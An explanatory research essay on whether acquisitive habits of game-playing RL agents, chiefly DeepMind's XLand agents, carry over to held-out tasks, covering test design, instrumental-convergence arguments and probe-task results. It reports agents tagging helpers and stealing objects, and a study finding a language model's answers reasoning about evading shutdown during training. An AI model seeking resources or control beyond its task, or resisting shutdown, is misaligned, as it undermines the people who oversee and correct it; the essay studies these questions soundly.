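# Whether acquisitive habits learned in games carry over to unseen tasks in procedurally generated worlds

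## The question and what would count as an answer

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a video game, and receives points according to a scoring rule. Training makes the actions that led to points more likely next time. Agents trained in games often learn to grab objects, hold on to them, gather supplies and control space, because many games reward these things or require them along the way. Several groups have trained single agents across huge numbers of games generated by algorithm, and the best-known settings are DeepMind's XLand and the Neural MMO competitions. An agent trained this way may have learned to pick up a key when a locked door stands in the way, or it may have learned to pick up keys whether or not they are useful. Both habits produce the same behavior as long as every key has a door,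 so telling them apart requires a new task where the key opens nothing.

### How training shapes a policy

One play of a game is an episode. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen, and takes an action, and the game gives a number, the reward. The agent turns observations into actions using a policy, written π(a|s), which is the probability of action a in situation s. In modern work the policy is a neural network. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Most systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and a quick success is worth more than a slow one.

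The network starts out random and plays many episodes. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts the network to make actions followed by better-than-expected returns more probable. The update doesn't record why an action helped. If picking up a key preceded reward in nearly every training episode, the update strengthens picking up keys. Whether it also links this behaviour to the presence of a lock depends on what the training episodes included.

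### Generated worlds and held-out tests

An agent that trains on one fixed level can memorise a sequence of moves. This is much harder in a procedurally generated world, which an algorithm builds from random choices, usually starting from a single number called a seed, so that each episode can have a new layout. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, the usual protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and then measure the score over the full range of levels the generator can produce. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training on the new levels.

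Designers of such tests withhold something from training, and their choice determines what the test can show. At minimum, they withhold some layouts, so the agent faces walls in new places but the same rules, objects and goal. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test when training has already drawn on the generator's whole range, because new seeds then check for little beyond memorisation.

Designers can also test agents against opponents that were absent from training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a DeepMind test suite for groups of agents, allows unlimited practice in the game and then places the agents among others they have not encountered. This matters for acquisition because the value of holding a resource depends on which other agents are competing for it.

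A held-out task can change the goal while keeping the world and its objects familiar. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, the XLand paper, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) build goals from simple relations, such as holding a yellow sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight, and keep some of the resulting games for testing. Taking an object can be essential in one game and pointless in another, even if the screen looks the same. The agent therefore needs some indication of the current goal. A policy that receives a description of its task as input is called task-conditioned. Tests of this kind were scarce when Kirk and colleagues did their count. Of 55 environments, 42 varied the starting state, 20 varied the reward, and none varied the reward alone.

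The largest step is to a new game, with its own rules, objects and controls. *SIMA 2* (2025), on a Google DeepMind agent for commercial video games, reports separate results for new tasks in familiar games and for two environments absent from training, *ASKA* and the Minecraft-based MineDojo. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) makes a similar split on a small scale. It tests its agent on 32 unseen layouts of a game the agent knows, and then tests an agent trained on Minesweeper on a different game, FrozenLake.

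It is harder to guarantee that a task is unseen when a model has been trained on much of the internet. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-ceiling results on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. It does not call these results held-out, because two of the models were released after the games became public and their training data may have included the games.

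A more novel task is not necessarily a better test of acquisitive habits. An agent in an unfamiliar game may ignore every object because it cannot work the controls. Changing only the layout can reveal a habit if the new levels contain more keys than locks, because the agent can then collect more keys than it needs.

### Acquisitive habits and the argument about risk

An acquisitive habit is a learned tendency to take, keep or stockpile objects, or to control space, whether or not the current task rewards it. An agent that gathers wood because its task calls for a wooden bridge has shown a skill, and the wood is an instrumental goal, something the agent pursues because it helps to reach something else. The agent shows a habit only if it keeps gathering wood when the task no longer calls for a bridge.

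Game-playing agents that hoard keys are harmless, but they are of interest because of a long-running argument about AI risk. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) calls an action convergently instrumental when it helps with a range of objectives, and defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists acquiring tools and resources among the subgoals that would serve many final goals. Predicting how trained systems will behave takes a further step. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes the argument that a model trained towards many goals in many environments, where gaining power keeps helping, would "generalize the lesson" and seek power in new settings too. He does not accept this as proof, because he thinks the argument hides many assumptions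 and that generalisation across millions of environments has repeatedly turned out to be hard to predict.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help with most goals from the claim that most agents will pursue them. The first can be true without the second, because agents may also care about other things. He also doubts that examples from very simple agents, such as those that collect keys, reveal much about systems trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the instrumental convergence argument, finding an important kernel of truth in it, but expects it to predict behaviour better where agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which no agent in a maze has. Experiments in games can therefore provide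 evidence about whether varied training turns a useful behaviour into a general tendency, but they cannot settle how far a powerful system would take it.

Training may not push a model in the expected direction, so its effect has to be measured. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, put the same 76 prompts to successive saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, and used a second model to judge whether each answer showed reasoning expected under the risk argument, such as evading shutdown. The share of answers judged to show it was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, 46.1% at an early point during it, and 11.8% at the end. The 46.1% figure is the least reliable, because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at that point. Still, a researcher who tested only one of the two later versions would have reported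 a rise or a fall depending on which one they chose.

### Three things an agent might do with a useless key

Suppose an agent that has learned to fetch keys and open doors is put in a maze with an exit, a key off to one side, and no lock. It may walk straight to the exit, in which case it has dropped the behaviour. It may collect the key before leaving, which takes longer. Or it may do neither properly, getting stuck in a corner and perhaps running into the key by chance as it wanders.

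Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) drew the distinction between the last two cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training was meant to instil. In a capability failure, the agent does badly because it lacks the skill. They also express the distinction mathematically, by asking whether an agent's path is better explained by some goal or by a mechanical rule without one. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes unworkable in larger worlds, so most experiments have to count what agents do instead.

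This definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires a low reward in the new setting. It can therefore exclude a habit that carries over but adds only a few steps, because those steps may barely reduce the reward.

The agent, as well as the experimenter, must be able to tell that the key is useless. If the agent sees only part of the maze, there could be a locked door out of view, and taking the key is a sensible precaution. A fair test shows or tells the agent that there is no lock.

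### A test that would tell them apart

A striking video of an agent grabbing a pointless object proves very little. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares recent research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied too heavily on anecdote and read human traits into the animals. Better evidence would be a count of how often the agent grabs such objects, compared with a baseline.

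The main measure is how often the agent collects an object, such as a key, when doing so has no value. This rate means little by itself, because some objects lie on the way to the exit. The experimenter therefore runs a matched control, a second test that is identical except that the key is replaced by a stone, which never had any use in training. The experimenter then runs both tests on an untrained agent, the same network before any learning, to see how often the maze layout and random movement alone lead it to collect each object.

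Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that each agent plays 100 runs with a useless key and 100 with a useless stone.

| Invented example | Took the key | Took the stone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 30 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Untrained agent | 8 of 100 | 7 of 100 |

The trained agent takes the key 18 percentage points more often than the stone. The untrained agent shows a gap of 1 point, so training accounts for about (30 − 12) − (8 − 7) = 17 points. With 100 runs per cell, and treating the runs as independent, the 95% margin of error on that figure is roughly 13 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain and could plausibly be from 4 to 30 points. These figures also concern only one trained network, so a claim about the training method would need several networks trained from different random starts.

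An agent that grabs everything would take stones as readily as keys, so the gap between the two would disappear even though the habit was at its broadest. The stone column would reveal this habit, because a trained agent would take far more stones than an untrained one. Here the difference is 5 points with a margin of about 8, so the invented agent is drawn to keys but not clearly to objects in general.

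An untrained agent is an imperfect baseline because it usually covers less ground than a trained one, and so has fewer chances to run into objects by accident. For a game about reaching a coin, Langosco and colleagues instead estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Agents that seemed to ignore the coin missed it slightly less often than this estimate predicted. In the invented maze, we can similarly count how often the trained agent crosses the key's square when the square is empty. If that happens in 10 runs of 100, the 12 stones are close to what accident would produce, while 20 of the 30 keys are not explained by accident.

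Lack of skill has to be checked separately. One way is to restore the lock, so that the agent needs the key to get out. If it then fetches the key and gets out in nearly every run, lack of skill is unlikely to explain why it takes the key when it doesn't need it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses a comparable pair of tasks for language-model agents doing office-style computer work. A shortcut is permitted in both versions but helps in only one, and task completion is recorded separately from use of the shortcut. Another way is to count the runs in which the agent reaches neither object. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offered maze agents 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and logged every episode that hit the 200-step limit with neither object reached. Counting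 these episodes separately helps distinguish an agent that got lost from one that has no preference.

### Why a high score is not enough

Suppose the invented agent reaches the exit in 98 of its 100 runs with the key, and fetching the key adds four steps. If the game gives one point for reaching the exit and ignores time, the habit doesn't affect the score, which is 98%. With a discount of 0.99 per step, each detour reduces that run's return by about 4%, but only 30 runs include one, so the average falls by about 1.2%, which nobody would notice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a real system, which had a success rate of 98.9% in a grid where it picked up a useless key in 17% of runs.

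The mix of test tasks can hide a habit even more thoroughly. If holding objects earns reward in 90 of 100 held-out tasks, an agent that always grabs them will do well on most of the tasks, and its average will look like evidence of flexible, general skill. Stooke and colleagues make a broader point about their own tests: an average over many tasks can hide an agent's failures when those failures occupy a small part of the task space. The tasks where acquiring objects is useless may be such a part. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that spends the episode hoarding and an agent that cannot find the exit both earn no reward.

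## XLand: how the agents were trained, and what the held-out scores and ablations measure

XLand, which DeepMind introduced in July 2021, is a promising place to look for acquisitive habits because its agents receive their goal as an input, and only some goals reward holding an object. Others reward leaving an object alone, and in games such as hide and seek the goal doesn't involve an object. DeepMind tested the agents on thousands of held-out tasks and also retrained them with parts of the method removed. Both sets of results measure how much reward the agents earned, so what they show about habits depends on what the games rewarded and how the scores were calculated.

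### Worlds, players and gadgets

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players (the other agents in the same episode). The world is a walled 3D arena. A program fills a grid with floor tiles at up to six heights, joins them with ramps, and places objects on top. The objects come in three colours (black, purple and yellow) and four shapes (cubes, spheres, pyramids and flat slabs). Stooke and colleagues estimated that a 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

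Up to three players share the arena, each seeing it in first person. A player can walk, look around, and use a beam to pick up an object and carry it. Each player also has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds, then returns it to its starting position. A player with the tagging gadget can keep a rival away from an object or a piece of ground without holding anything, so counting held objects would leave out some of the ways an agent can take control. An episode lasts 900 timesteps, or two minutes at normal speed.

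### Goals and reward

Goals are built from four relations. "Near" means within one metre, "on" means touching a floor of a given colour, "see" means having something in view, and "hold" means carrying an object with the beam. Applying these relations to the players, objects and floors gives 212 atomic predicates, which are basic statements such as hold(me, purple sphere) and on(black cube, orange floor). Each is true or false at any moment, and a goal can require either.

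Eighteen of the 212 predicates are about holding an object, nine for the player itself and nine for an opponent. Picking things up is useful more often than that count suggests. For example, a player that needs to get a black cube onto an orange floor usually has to carry it there.

None of the predicates involves a slab, so holding one never earned reward in itself, although a slab could still be useful as a tool. The slab is therefore close to the useless stone in the invented maze test. A researcher could compare how often agents pick up slabs and spheres when the goal calls for neither, but Stooke and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

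A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of predicates that must all be true at once. Stooke and colleagues give this example, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

g = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃ ∧ φ₄)

Here φ₁ means that the player holds a purple sphere, φ₂ that it is near a yellow sphere, φ₃ that it sees an opponent, and φ₄ that the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere. Each φ equals 1 when true and 0 when false. The reward in state s is:

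r(s) = max[min(φ₁, φ₂), min(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄)]

Each minimum is 1 only if every predicate in that option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option has all its predicates true. A player earns a point at every timestep while it carries the purple sphere beside the yellow one. If it drops the purple sphere with no opponent in view, both options fail and it stops earning points.

Under this rule, a player earns reward for each timestep spent in the goal state. With the goal hold(me, purple sphere), a player that picks up the sphere at timestep 40 and keeps it to the end collects 861 points before discounting, while one that drops it after ten timesteps and never picks it up again collects 10. Training on such goals therefore rewards keeping an object as well as taking it. Holding an object does not necessarily deny it to a rival, though, because two players in XLand can hold the same object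 at once.

At each timestep the agent receives an image, a few readings from its body (including whether it is holding something) and its goal. It does not receive the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

Later work has kept the relations but sometimes hidden the goal from the agent. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses XLand-MiniGrid, a flat grid version of XLand with goals such as AgentHold and AgentNear. The agent has to discover its goal from the results of its actions, so picking up an unexplained object can be a sensible experiment. In the original XLand, an agent whose stated goal is to see its opponent has much less to learn from picking up a cube.

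### How DeepMind trained the agents

An untrained agent would learn nothing from most tasks drawn at random from such a large space, because it would never earn any reward. DeepMind therefore filtered the tasks through what it called dynamic task generation. For each proposed task, the system ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that chose actions at random. It kept the task if the agent seldom scored highly but reliably beat random play, and random play scored poorly. In one example setting, the agent had to beat random play by at least two points in all ten episodes.

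The filter probably changed how often training rewarded taking things. For example, a player acting at random almost always satisfies a goal that only requires not holding a purple sphere, so the filter would normally reject that task. A goal of holding a purple sphere can pass once the agent is sometimes able to find one. Conditions against holding could still appear inside more complicated goals, but the simplest tasks that rewarded leaving objects alone would have been rare. Stooke and colleagues tracked five properties of the tasks that passed, including how competitive the games were and how strong the opponents were, but not the share of tasks that rewarded holding objects.

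The filter's thresholds also changed during training, through a method called population-based training. DeepMind trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds, and regularly compared their scores on a separate set of validation tasks. When one agent clearly outperformed another, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly changed some of the copy's settings. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, compares the filter to a teacher who adjusts the difficulty of lessons, but notes that the filter consists of only a few numbers and three rules.

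DeepMind repeated the whole process for five generations, using the best agent from each as the teacher for the next. New agents started from fresh networks and, for their first four billion timesteps, also learned to match the teacher's choice of actions. They did this only when they had not just received reward, so they copied the teacher while looking for a way to score and were freer to differ once they were scoring. If a teacher tended to pick up nearby objects during its search, this copying could have passed the tendency on, but Stooke and colleagues did not test for that.

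#### Self reward-play

In the first two generations, DeepMind used a different reward to make the agents explore. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that cannot see its score takes a risk whenever it moves something, because it may already be in a rewarding state and spoil it. Self reward-play removes this risk by paying the agent for making its goal true, then for making it false, then for making it true again:

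r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

The new reward r′ₜ is 1 whenever the ordinary reward switches between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The training method also set the discount to zero at each switch, so an agent learned to reach the next switch quickly, regardless of what came after it.

For the goal of holding a purple sphere, self reward-play gives one point for picking the sphere up and another for putting it down, with no further reward for keeping it. The first two generations therefore had an incentive to handle objects but not to hoard them. The last three were trained on the ordinary reward, which gave them an incentive to keep the objects their goals required them to hold. An agent could have carried over a tendency to handle objects from the early generations without any tendency to keep them, so a test would need to record pickups separately from time spent holding.

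#### The goal-attention network

The agent's network handles observations and goals partly separately. One part builds a running summary of the episode without using the goal. Another predicts which of the goal's predicates are currently true. A goal-attention module then uses the goal to select relevant information from the summary, first for the whole goal and then for each option alone, and estimates the reward that would follow from each. If an option appears more valuable than the whole goal, the module switches to acting on that option.

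The design relies on the fact that adding another way to earn reward cannot reduce the most a player could earn. Formally, V*(g) ≥ max V*(gᵢ), where V* is the best achievable return, g is the whole goal, and the gᵢ are its separate options. The trained agent's estimates satisfied this inequality about 90% of the time in goals with more than one option.

*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* argues that the network's design makes some of the agent's abilities less impressive. Switching between options is weaker evidence of flexible reasoning because DeepMind had built the meaning of "or" into the network. The same design should also make it easier for an agent to ignore objects that its goal does not mention, since the goal directly influences which information reaches the policy. The agent still needs an incentive to learn this, and a harmless extra pickup may reduce its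 reward too little to provide one.

### What the agents had not seen

DeepMind created its held-out games by listing unique games and dividing them between a test set and the validation set that guided training. The system rejected any proposed training game that matched one in either set or differed from it only in colour. For example, if a test game involved holding a yellow sphere, an otherwise identical game with a purple sphere could not appear in training. DeepMind held out worlds in a similar way, so a test task combined an unseen game with an unseen layout.

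The agents trained on a tiny fraction of the games XLand can generate. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a blog post published with the paper, reports that training used roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, combined into 3.4 million tasks. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion timesteps, which would take about 850 years at normal speed. With three options of three predicates each, XLand allows more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

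The procedure makes it unlikely that the agents had memorised answers, but they may still have trained on the same goals. A game includes the goals of all its players, so changing one player's goal creates a new game. Hide and seek, for instance, was absent from training, but Stooke and colleagues note that agents trained on games in which their own goal was to see the other player, who was pursuing something else. An agent could likewise have practised holding a purple sphere many times before meeting that goal in a held-out game where the opponent had a different goal.

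Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity in the Alignment Newsletter, concluded that the agents had learned general strategies for a specific class of XLand games. He predicted that they would fail on goals outside the language of their training, such as moving all the pyramids near each other, because they had never encountered the word "all". He reasoned that a trained network generalizes across changes in a feature mainly when that feature varied during training. XLand varied which objects mattered and whether holding them earned reward. By Shah's reasoning, the agents had a good chance of learning to pick things up selectively, at least in worlds like those they trained in.

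### What the test scores mean

The test set contained 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent played each pair with each of seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moved and another acted at random. The rest were agents that DeepMind had trained earlier on simpler versions of the tasks. The designers balanced the games for competitiveness and complexity, but not for whether holding an object helped.

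Stooke and colleagues report three main figures, shown here for the best agent at the end of the self reward-play stage and for the final agent.

| Result on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

Participation is the share of tasks in which the agent earns reward for at least one timestep. One point out of a possible 900 is enough, so an agent that briefly touches the right object counts the same as one that holds it for two minutes. Most of the 5% of tasks in which the agent earned no reward were impossible even for people, such as making an unwilling opponent hold something. With the impossible tasks removed, the final agent participated in every task.

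The normalised score compares an agent's return on each goal with the return that the best mixture of agents from a fixed pool could secure against the most difficult co-players in that pool. DeepMind set that benchmark return at 100%. The 82% figure means that the final agent scored at least 82% on about nine-tenths of the test games, and the 112% figure means that it scored at least 112% on half of them. An agent can score above 100% and still fall short of perfect play. If the best mixture averaged 400 points out of a possible 900 on some goal, a score of 112% would be 448 points. DeepMind's blog post gives slightly lower final figures, with 94% participation and a median of 110%.

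Comparing agents with one another can hide a habit they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent could earn 800 points by keeping its opponent in view, but earns 780 because it first spends 20 timesteps picking up a cube. If the reference score were 800, the agent would score 97.5%. If the agents in the pool also picked up a cube first, the reference score would be 780 and the agent would score 100%. In either case, carrying the cube for the rest of the episode would not lower the score further, provided it did not block the agent's view or slow it down.

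Stooke and colleagues also compared scores for different types of goal. The final agent improved most over the baseline when it had to bring two objects together, and less when the goal involved a player, such as holding a purple sphere. This is evidence about the agent's skill at moving objects when it is rewarded for moving them, but it doesn't show whether the agent picked them up when it gained nothing by doing so.

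### What the ablations measured

An ablation retrains a system with one component removed to find out what that component contributed. In one group of ablations, DeepMind measured participation early in training. With the full method, agents reached 84% participation after 16 billion timesteps. Participation fell substantially as the researchers removed the task filter, then the zero discount in self reward-play, and then self reward-play itself. With none of these, the agents learned nothing useful. Self reward-play therefore helped agents find reward in more games, as DeepMind intended.

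The researchers measured later training by the 10th-percentile normalised score after 20 billion timesteps. Removing population-based training lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attention network with a simpler one lowered it by roughly another 30%. In a separate run that started from the full method, removing only the task filter lowered the score by about 65%, so the three losses cannot be added together. The researchers also kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, and the fifth reached higher scores in the same amount of time.

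All of these experiments measured participation or score. None recorded how often the agents picked up objects, how long they held them, or whether the goal gave them a reason to. The run without the task filter could have been especially informative, because the filter probably removed the simplest tasks that rewarded agents for leaving objects alone. If the filtered agents had held objects they didn't need more often than the unfiltered ones did, that would have been evidence that the choice of training tasks encouraged the habit. The 65% fall in score is compatible with an increase, a decrease or no change in how often agents held such objects.

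Behaviour can differ even when scores are similar. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in procedurally generated worlds. When they limited some agents' vision to the area in front of them, major differences in behaviour did not show up in the final performance figures. They also logged individual actions in unseen arenas and found, for example, that skilled agents ate about once every 95 timesteps. A similar log of pickups in XLand would show directly whether an agent kept taking objects that its goal did not require.

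DeepMind had the data to measure the share of time that the agent spent holding an object when its goal mentioned none. To study the network's internal activity, Stooke and colleagues sampled 180,000 moments from test episodes and labelled each by whether the agent was holding an object. They could identify holding from the network's activity with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, but they did not publish how often the agent held an object. Sorting the same moments by goal would have produced this measurement.

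## XLand: what the agents did when holding or dominating did not pay

Stooke and colleagues scored the XLand agents and also described their behaviour. They wrote 42 probe tasks by hand, each meant to reveal one particular behaviour, and kept them all out of training. The tasks included versions of capture the flag and hide and seek. On several of them, the researchers watched the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations play and described how they differed. For a few other questions, they ran large experiments and counted outcomes. They did not set out to test for acquisitive habits, so the results bear on such habits only indirectly. The evidence that a habit carried over is mostly anecdotal, while the evidence against includes some measurements, most of them weaker than they first appear.

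### Tagging whoever holds the object

The paper's introduction describes the behaviour closest to a carried-over habit. The agents would tag another player who was holding an object related to their own goal, whatever that player meant to do with it. Tagging briefly removes a player from the world. Stooke and colleagues list this among behaviours that are widely useful but not the best choice in any specific task.

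Suppose the agent is rewarded when a purple cube is next to a black pyramid, and a co-player with the same goal is already carrying the cube there. Tagging the co-player removes a helper and delays the reward. An agent that tags anyway, like the one that fetches a key in a maze without locks, is doing what usually works in a case where it doesn't.

However, XLand does not show players each other's goals, so the agent cannot tell a helper from a thief until the other player puts the cube down. Training also gave the agent more reason to expect a thief, because from the third generation on, the task filter shifted towards more competitive games and stronger co-players. If most players who held the agent's object in training were rivals, tagging on sight was a reasonable bet. The tagging also depends on whether the object matters to the agent's own goal. An agent with a general tendency to disarm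 others would tag players whatever they held, and the researchers do not describe that behaviour.

They give no rate, so the agents may have done this nearly always or only in a few memorable episodes. XLand's goal language would allow a cleaner test, because some goals require the opponent to hold something, such as hold(opponent, purple cube). A researcher could give the agent this goal and pair it with a scripted opponent that picks up the purple cube and keeps it. The agent would then earn a point at every timestep by leaving the opponent alone, and it could tell this from its goal. Tagging the opponent would be hard to explain as a precaution.

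### Throwing objects about when stuck

In another probe task, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor that no ramp reached. The world generator never produced this situation in training. The agent first moved around the raised block, apparently looking for a way up, then began throwing objects around. About five seconds into the episode, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, and a moment later the pyramid came into view. The agent's internal estimate of future reward rose sharply, and the agent walked up the slab to the pyramid.

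The agent handled objects, including a slab that no goal rewarded, but it threw them away instead of hoarding them. Stooke and colleagues suggest two explanations, either of which would count as exploration. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have learned to stir up its surroundings when it didn't know what to do.

The XLand paper describes similar behaviour in a puzzle with three cubes. The agent had to place the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other, which requires a line with purple in the middle. It first pushed the cubes together. At about ten seconds it looked at an arrangement in which black and yellow were too close, then kept moving the cubes. At around 50 seconds it came upon an arrangement that worked, looked at it, and stopped, although it could not see its reward.

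If an agent handles objects in order to find a solution, it should stop once it finds one. Stopping is weak evidence against an acquisitive habit, though, because moving a cube at that point would have put the reward at risk. A better test would leave a spare cube nearby that had nothing to do with the goal. The agent could pick it up without risking the reward, and a researcher could count how often it did.

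Exploration can also look like acquisition in a simple log, because an agent that tries every object once while searching will record many pickups, most of them brief. Self reward-play in the first two generations may have encouraged this. DeepMind was cautious about intention in its blog post, noting that the agents' behaviours often looked accidental but occurred consistently. The post also shows the same agents reaching the purple pyramid in several ways, which makes a single lucky throw a less likely explanation. The agents failed on tasks that required several ramps.

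Another of their failures bears on the wider argument about power. In the gap tasks, the target lay on the far side of a chasm that players could not get out of, and the agents fell in. The training worlds had no inescapable regions, and Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agents assumed they could not get trapped. An agent that had learned to protect its ability to pursue many goals should have stayed away from the edge if it could recognise the danger, but these agents had never had a reason to learn to do either.

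### Games that pay for control

Some of the most aggressive behaviour in the paper comes from games that reward it. In king of the hill, the agent earns reward while it is the only player on the white floor at the top of a hill. Agents from both generations stayed there once they reached it and pushed the co-player away whenever it came close, though the fourth-generation agent sometimes got stuck in a loop and failed to reach the top. In another probe task, the agent earned reward whenever any co-player was not touching a floor. Every player had a tagging gadget, so tagging a rival was an obvious way to score.

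These cases are evidence of skill but not of habit, because the goal required the behaviour. An agent that can hold a hill against a rival but leaves a rival alone in another game probably doesn't do so for lack of skill.

The rock-paper-scissors game is less simple. Stooke and colleagues call it XRPS, and it gives each player three spheres to choose from:

- Holding yellow pays unless the opponent holds yellow or purple.
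- Holding purple pays unless the opponent holds purple or black.
- Holding black pays unless the opponent holds black or yellow.

In the probe version, the co-player's only goal was to hold the yellow sphere. The fourth-generation agent tended to pick a sphere at random, and earned nothing when it picked the black one. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere from the co-player and kept it while the co-player tried to get it back.

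Holding the yellow sphere earned reward, which gave the agent a reason to steal it, but it could have earned the same reward by picking up the purple sphere and leaving the yellow one with the co-player. Neither agent deliberately looked for the purple sphere. The later agent may have preferred taking what another player held, or it may never have worked out that the purple sphere was the better choice. Either explanation fits the researchers' description, because they do not report how often the agent stole the yellow sphere or how often the purple one was in view.

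### Letting go of the rolling sphere

Stop Rolling is the probe task that most directly penalises holding. A purple sphere starts at the top of a slope with a red floor at the bottom. The agent earns reward while the sphere is off the red floor and the agent is not holding it. Holding the sphere for the whole episode would keep it from reaching the bottom but earn no reward.

The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and let it drop, earning reward briefly while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and used its body to block the way down. It often pinned the sphere against a wall, still on the slope, and then collected reward for the rest of the episode without moving.

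Neither agent clung to the sphere, and the more trained one needed to hold it less. The earlier agent's repeated lifting could be left over from a habit of holding, but a lack of skill explains it more easily, since the agent had found a way to earn some reward and had not found a better one. The later agent still controlled the sphere with its body, as the task required, so the result concerns holding in particular.

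Holding the sphere also clearly reduced reward here, because the agent earned none while holding it. Habits are most likely to persist through training when they lose the agent little reward. An agent could release the sphere when holding it loses a point per timestep and still carry a cube around in a game where doing so doesn't reduce its reward.

*How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* lists a variant of Stop Rolling, apparently with the freeze gadget, among the tasks in which the agents scored. An agent needed only some reward to count as scoring, and lifting and dropping the sphere would also have earned that.

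### The contested sphere

To study how agents treat one another, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 checkpoints of the fifth-generation agent, which are copies of the network taken ten billion timesteps apart during training. They played every checkpoint against itself and every other, giving 13² = 169 pairings. The agent had never trained against any of these copies.

One experiment tested whether agents avoid conflict when they have an alternative. The two players had these goals:

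g₁ = on(purple sphere, orange floor) ∨ on(yellow sphere, orange floor)

g₂ = on(yellow sphere, grey floor)

The first player could use either sphere, while the second needed the yellow one. Both spheres were equally far away, and the players could see all the target floors from the start. Each pairing played 1,000 episodes, for a total of 169,000.

Later checkpoints chose the uncontested purple sphere more often. As this tendency grew, scores stayed about the same when a checkpoint played a copy of itself, so avoiding conflict did not bring a higher return on this task. An early checkpoint that kept going for the contested sphere scored lower and lower as its opponents became better trained.

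More training made the agent more willing to leave a disputed object alone, even though it gained nothing on average by doing so. On its face, this is the paper's best evidence against a growing tendency to grab or dominate. The lack of gain is odd, but it is also what one would expect of a carried-over habit. As training went on, the agent faced stronger co-players in more competitive games, where fighting over an object was probably not worthwhile. This varied training may have taught it a habit of leaving alone things that others wanted, which it then kept where it made no difference.

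The first player may have avoided conflict only because it had come to prefer purple spheres, or whichever sphere lay on a particular side. To avoid conflict deliberately, it would have to watch where the second player goes, since it doesn't know that player's goal. Every episode used the same world and the contested sphere was always yellow, so running 1,000 episodes per pairing reduces random error but cannot separate these explanations. A matched control would have the second player seek the purple sphere instead, or stand still. The published account describes neither control.

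### Cooperation and domination in Chicken

The Chicken experiment used the same 13 checkpoints and 169 pairings, but it varied the world, with one episode per pairing in each of 1,000 test worlds. Chicken is a standard game in which each player would like to dominate, but both do badly if both try. Stooke and colleagues give these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player dominates |
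|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Player dominates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every goal in the game is about seeing. To cooperate, a player needs its opponent to see a yellow pyramid. To dominate, the player needs to see the pyramid while its opponent does not. Both also require a clear line of sight between certain other objects. There is one way to cooperate and two ways to dominate, one using a black cube and sphere and the other a purple cube and sphere.

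The payoff of 2 in the table counts those two options. XLand gives at most one point per timestep however many options are true, so a player that dominates has an extra way to score but scores no more per timestep than a player that has satisfied the cooperative option.

When a checkpoint played a copy of itself, cooperation increased with training, but against checkpoints from very early in training, the agents dominated more. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder with a weak partner because it requires two capable players. In their conclusion, they describe a tendency to cooperate more with competent agents. The Alignment Newsletter's summary also reports more cooperation between agents of roughly equal ability.

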